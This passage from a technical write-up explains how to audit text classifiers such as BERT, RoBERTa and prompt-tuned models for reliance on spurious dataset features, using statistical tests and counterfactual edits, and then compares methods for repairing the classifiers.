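The test in step 3 is *Fisher's exact test*. It starts from four counts, of examples with and without the feature and with and without the label, and gives the probability of a table at least this uneven if the two were unrelated. With 172 rules and three labels, there are 516 tests, and about 26 would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ *p*-values from smallest to largest and accepts all those up to the last one that satisfies

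$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05.$$

This keeps the expected share of false associations among the accepted ones at about 5% or less, a more lenient standard than Gardner and colleagues applied to the words in SNLI.

The association must also be strong enough, with an *odds ratio* of at least 1.5. Of the examples with a negation word in the hypothesis, 53% are contradictions, so the odds are 0.53/0.47, or 1.13. Among the other examples, the share works out at about 28%, which gives odds of 0.40. The odds ratio, calculated before rounding, is 2.86.

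One of the pairs edited in step 5 is about temples in Nepal. The premise says that Hindu and Buddhist temples may both take the form of a pagoda. The hypothesis says that neither may, because no one knows this style of construction. GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown", and removed "all" from the premise. The sentences still contradict each other, but four of the ten rules that were true of the original pair are false of the edited one.

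The procedure runs the code to confirm that the feature is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the edited pair without seeing the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. For the accepted edits, the measure is the average change in probability,

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[p(y \mid x'_j) - p(y \mid x_j)\big],$$

where $x_j$ is an original pair, $x'_j$ is its edited version and $y$ is the label that the feature favours. Ravuru and Srivastava consider reliance confirmed if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired *t*-test gives a *p*-value below 0.01.

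### Results for inference, sentiment and toxicity

The edits confirmed nine of the ten features on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The results were the same for all three training runs of each model. The changes in probability in this table appear to be BERT's:

| Feature | Label it favours | Odds ratio | Average change (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | both |
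| words in common exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | both |
| over 40% of all distinct words in common | entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | both |
| hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | both |
| "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | both |
| negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | both |
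| opposing absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "and", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

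Three of the nine confirmed features measure word overlap and most of the others involve negation, so they are not nine separate shortcuts. The models differed even though both learned from the same data. Removing three of the features changed RoBERTa's predictions by less than 3 points. Dataset statistics could not have revealed this difference, and neither could the error comparison in step 4, because all ten features passed it on both models.

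Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last feature in the table as evidence that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee reliance. This is weak evidence, because the test failed to confirm reliance on the feature but didn't show that BERT ignores it. The average change of −7.4 points is close to the −7.9 for negation words, which passed, but the test used only 27 edited pairs for this feature, compared with 421 for negation words. With the same average and spread, about 70 pairs would have been enough to pass.

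On two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, the procedure found features with average odds ratios of about 5, but the edits confirmed none of the 13 that had enough examples to test. The features were words such as "terrible" and "excellent", and removing them changed the probabilities by less than 1 point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct, since such words express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. The edits had to preserve the opinion, so BERT evidently recognised it from other words too. However, they tested only one training run.

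The changes were much larger on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Edits that removed terms such as "idiot" and "stupid", often along with other features, lowered BERT's probability for the toxic label by 67 points. Insults are relevant to toxicity, just as "terrible" is relevant to sentiment, but a classifier can still use them as a shortcut. If the edited comments were still toxic, as intended, BERT was recognising particular insults and missing hostility expressed in other ways.

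### When an edit changes more than the feature

A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits for Ravuru and Srivastava and found that 94 had kept the correct label. On NLI, 45 of 50 edits had kept it. The five NLI failures were borderline, for example because "rarely" had replaced "never", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair.

Even a few such errors matter when the measured effects are 7 to 15 points. If 10% of the edits change the correct label, a perfect classifier should change its predictions for those pairs, and its average probability for the original label could fall by up to 10 points. That drop would look like reliance on the feature, even though the classifier had labeled every sentence correctly.

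The original pairs also came from the classifier's training data. BERT may be more confident about sentences it was trained on several times, in which case any rewording could lower the probability.

RoBERTa's results are somewhat reassuring because its predictions hardly changed for three features, even though it had the same training data and the same edits. Faulty edits and memorised sentences therefore can't have had much effect on RoBERTa for those features. The overlap features passed on both models, so they can't be checked this way.

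A better check would add a control edit that changes about as many words but leaves the feature in place. If removing the feature lowers the probability by 12 points and the control edit lowers it by 5, only 7 points are attributable to the feature. Editing pairs the classifier has never seen would also help.

The edits can also understate reliance. The rule for negation words lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the Nepal edit passes the check even though the new hypothesis still contains a negation. A classifier that responds to negation in general might not change its prediction.

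When several features occur in one pair, the standard procedure tries to remove them together, so the measured change is an upper limit on each feature's contribution. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava also tried removing one feature at a time. On BERT, all ten features except interjections still passed.

Some automatic checks can exclude poor edits. *DynaCF* (2026), which tests reward models (models that score answers for use in training), discards an edit if too few of the original words remain or, in fields such as mathematics, if any number has changed. When no valid edit remains, it sets the example's sensitivity to zero. This is a cautious choice when the purpose is to reduce the weight of suspicious training examples. In an audit, however, a zero score would treat missing evidence as evidence that the model doesn't rely on the feature.

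#### Features that help determine the label

Removing a word is the wrong test for some features. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish a feature's necessity from its sufficiency. A feature's *necessity* for a label is the probability that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. Its *sufficiency* is the probability that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that example's label to the first one. A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, so a good classifier should ignore it. A negation word in NLI has high necessity but low sufficiency, so a good classifier has to use it together with the rest of the text.

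The example of the boy in the pool shows what this means for edits:

| Change | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Classifier that follows "nobody" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | A boy in a large pool. | Nobody is in a pool. | contradiction | contradiction |
| remove the negation | A boy in a large pool. | Somebody is in a pool. | entailment | probably not contradiction |
| reword the hypothesis | A boy in a large pool. | The pool is empty. | contradiction | may no longer be contradiction |
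| replace the premise | The hotel pool is closed and empty. | Nobody is in a pool. | entailment | contradiction |

Removing the negation changes the correct label, so a good classifier and one that relies on the negation word should both change their answers. Rewording the hypothesis tests whether the classifier depends on that word. Replacing the premise tests whether the word alone is enough to make the classifier answer "contradiction".

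But a new premise can also make the problem harder for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on two sets of pairs with high word overlap but no entailment. It was right on 56.2% of those from HANS and 93.6% of those from MultiNLI. They point out that HANS requires understanding constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice. A classifier's apparent reliance on overlap can therefore depend heavily on how the test changes the context. An auditor could keep the replacement premises short and similar in style to the training data, and also test the classifier on the same premises with hypotheses that don't contain "nobody".

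#### Measuring the size of the change

Reliance can also produce only a small change in probability when the classifier is nearly certain. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses the change in *log-odds* instead, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The same influence, an increase of 1 in log-odds, raises a probability of 50% to 73% but a probability of 98% only to 99.3%.

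Under their assumptions, one can calculate how large the change should be in a classifier that has fully learned the correlation. One of their tasks is to tell from a biography whether someone is an attorney or a paralegal. In the training data, they made one gender appear in 95% of the biographies for one occupation and 5% for the other. If gender affects nothing relevant to the occupation, switching it should change the log-odds by

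$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 5.9,$$

which is enough to take a probability from 5% to 95%. A measured change of 3 would mean that the classifier used about half of the correlation, as measured on this scale.

### Edits with learned prompts

The models in *UNMASK* are fine-tuned, so training could change every weight. Ramati and colleagues did not edit inputs in their SNLI experiment, and no published study seems to have used edits to test a learned prompt for reliance on SNLI's artefacts.

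The closest precedent is a test by Ju and colleagues. They found words such as "taste" in their interpretation of learned prompts, then added sentences about food to film reviews. This was a small-scale use of a description to propose an edit.

In *Using Soft-Prompt Tuning to Evaluate Bias in Large Language Models*, Tian, Emerson and colleagues (2023) used sentence templates to test learned prompts for social bias. They trained prompts of eight vectors to classify sentiment with eight models from the OPT and LLaMA families. They filled templates such as "I identify as ___" with words for different identity groups. Each template has the same correct label whichever group is named (neutral in this example), so an ideal classifier would make the same number of errors for every group.

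With prompts trained on tweets, neutral and positive sentences about homosexual people were significantly more likely than average to be labelled negative in at least seven of the eight models. Prompts trained on film reviews gave similar but less consistent results. Tian and colleagues attribute such biases mainly to the fixed language models, which fits the similarity between the two sets of results. For age groups, the pattern depended more on the training set, so the learned prompts may have contributed too.

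An auditor can separate reliance added by the learned prompt from reliance already in the fixed model by running the same edits with the learned prompt and with a plain written instruction. If removing "outside" lowers the probability of entailment by 12 points with the learned prompt and by 4 points with the instruction, the fixed model's existing habits could account for the 4 points, while the other 8 suggest that training strengthened the shortcut. The written instruction may perform worse for other reasons, so the comparison works best on pairs that both versions classify correctly before editing, with changes measured in log-odds.

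### Combining descriptions, data and edits

A description of a learned prompt can suggest that the word "outside" leads the classifier to predict entailment, but it can't establish that the classifier relies on the word. Editing inputs can establish this, but someone has to know which feature to edit. An audit could therefore use the description to choose a feature, then edit inputs to test whether the classifier relies on it.

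1. Train several prompts from different starting values and generate many descriptions of each. Do the same for control prompts, and without any learned prompt.
2. Turn each recurring link between a feature and a label into a rule that a program can apply, and fix the list of rules before looking at the classifier's predictions.
3. Apply the rules to the training data. Test each association on one part of the data and check it on another.
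4. On labelled pairs that the prompts have not seen, compare errors with and without the feature, using only pairs for which the feature points to the wrong label and similar pairs without it.
5. For the remaining features, remove the feature from some pairs and add it to others, with control edits for comparison. A person should check a sample of the edits.
6. Calculate one average effect per learned prompt, so that many edits of similar sentences don't count as many independent results.

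A rule that fails step 3 is still worth testing on the classifier if it appears in most of the descriptions. The fixed model may already associate a word with a label, and a learned prompt may use this association even if the training data contain no such correlation. A shortcut confirmed in this way would be a real fault, though not an artefact of the dataset.

An auditor who has the prompt but not its training data cannot do step 3. The later steps still work, because they need only suitable labelled pairs, and the descriptions can supply the candidates.

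When the training data are available, *UNMASK* is a strong alternative to describing the learned prompt. Proposing its 625 candidates cost $1.40 in GPT-4o fees, and the whole MultiNLI run, including the edits, cost less than $10. The candidates also included combinations of words across both sentences, which a ranking of single words misses. On CivilComments, the ten words with the strongest associations were all insults, whereas the ten rules from *UNMASK* covered six of the dataset's eight identity groups.

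Descriptions could still save effort by indicating which of the many associations in the data a particular prompt uses. An experimenter could easily test this by taking 20 rules from the descriptions and the 20 highest-ranked rules from a search of the data, then testing both sets with the same edits. If the edits confirmed 12 rules from the descriptions and 5 from the search, the descriptions would have been useful even if the full search results also contained every confirmed rule.

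They might also suggest features that are hard to write as code. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this prevents their procedure from finding shortcuts based on topic or style. A language model could judge whether a hypothesis is written formally, but that adds another source of error. When Ravuru and Srivastava asked Qwen3-32B to detect features that code could also detect, its answers matched the code's 99.5% of the time for simple features and 84.8% for compound ones.

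### Repairing the classifier

Once an audit confirms a shortcut, the most direct repair is to change the training data. Wu and colleagues do this with *z-filtering*, which builds a new dataset in batches. Before adding a batch, it finds the 20 features with the highest *z*-statistics for each label in the data accepted so far, then rejects any new example that has a feature listed for its own label. If "outside" is listed for entailment, the filter rejects entailed hypotheses with the word and keeps neutral and contradictory ones. This continues until the association is weak enough for the word to leave the list.

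They trained BERT on the filtered data and tested it on the full SNLI test set and on its Hard part, the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong:

| Training data | Number of pairs | Full test set | Hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| original SNLI | 549,000 | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| filtered SNLI | 127,000 | 84.9% | 80.5% |
| filtered SNLI plus filtered machine-written pairs | 928,000 | 88.1% | 82.8% |

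Filtering alone removed more than three quarters of the data and barely changed the score on the Hard part. The 2.5-point gain came only after Wu and colleagues added new pairs.

The Hard part makes up about a third of the test set, so the scores imply that accuracy on the other two thirds fell from about 95% to 91%. The gap between the two parts shrank from about 15 points to 8, mostly because the classifier got worse on the easier pairs. Some of that loss is desirable if the original classifier relied on artefacts to get those pairs right. Errors in the machine-written pairs may account for the rest.

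Another kind of repair keeps the data and changes the loss. In a *product of experts*, a simple model learns to predict the label from the shortcut features alone. During training, the method multiplies its probabilities by those of the main classifier and rescales the result to sum to 1. Suppose there are two labels, and the simple model gives one of them 0.9 while the main classifier gives it 0.6. The combined probability is

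$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.6}{0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4} \approx 0.93.$$

If that label is correct, the loss is only 0.07, so the example does little to teach the main classifier the shortcut. If the other label is correct, the loss is 2.67, compared with 0.92 for the main classifier alone. Training therefore concentrates on examples where the shortcut fails. The simple model is no longer needed after training.

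Ravuru and Srivastava used a version that also gives more weight to rare combinations of feature and label. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI by no more than 1.2 points. Even so, BERT was right only 19% of the time when a hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise but did not follow from it.

*Last-layer retraining* assumes that a network may represent the relevant features well and merely give too much weight to the shortcut. It retrains only the final layer, on data in which every combination of feature and label is equally common, and keeps the rest of the network fixed. On CivilComments, this raised BERT's accuracy for the worst-performing combination of label and identity group from 59.0% to 71.8%. It didn't help on NLI, where BERT lost 3.4 points on MultiNLI without becoming more robust. In a study of medical data, Le,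 Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, also found that a retrained model remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

None of these experiments used learned prompts. A new dataset or a product of experts should be easy to apply to a learned prompt, since the developer can train the prompt's vectors on other examples or with another loss. Last-layer retraining has no exact equivalent, because a prompt-based classifier uses the language model's own output layer, which stays fixed. The developer could instead continue training the prompt on the balanced data.

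A classifier can also be repaired without retraining. Matton and colleagues edit each input to produce a version for every value of the shortcut, then average the classifier's predictions across the versions. If a classifier gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 when a hypothesis starts with "Indeed" and 0.3 when it doesn't, the average is 0.55 whichever version the user entered.

They tested this on language models of up to 12 billion weights, using test data that reversed the training correlation. In the setting closest to prompt tuning, where the training loss covered only the label, averaging raised the AUC for the occupation task from 0.378 to 0.945, as high as for models trained on balanced data. For grading solutions to mathematics problems, where the shortcut was a user's stated opinion of the solution, the AUC rose from 0.077 to 0.676, compared with 0.791 for balanced training.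 The method needs a known shortcut that an edit can change without affecting the correct label, so it would work for "Indeed" but not for negation.

After any repair, the developer should repeat the edits and also check accuracy on new examples, because a classifier that has become less certain about everything will also react less to an edit. In what appear to be the NLI experiments, last-layer retraining reduced the average effect of Ravuru and Srivastava's edits on BERT by 62%, but accuracy on BERT's weakest combination of label and negation fell from 62% to 38%.
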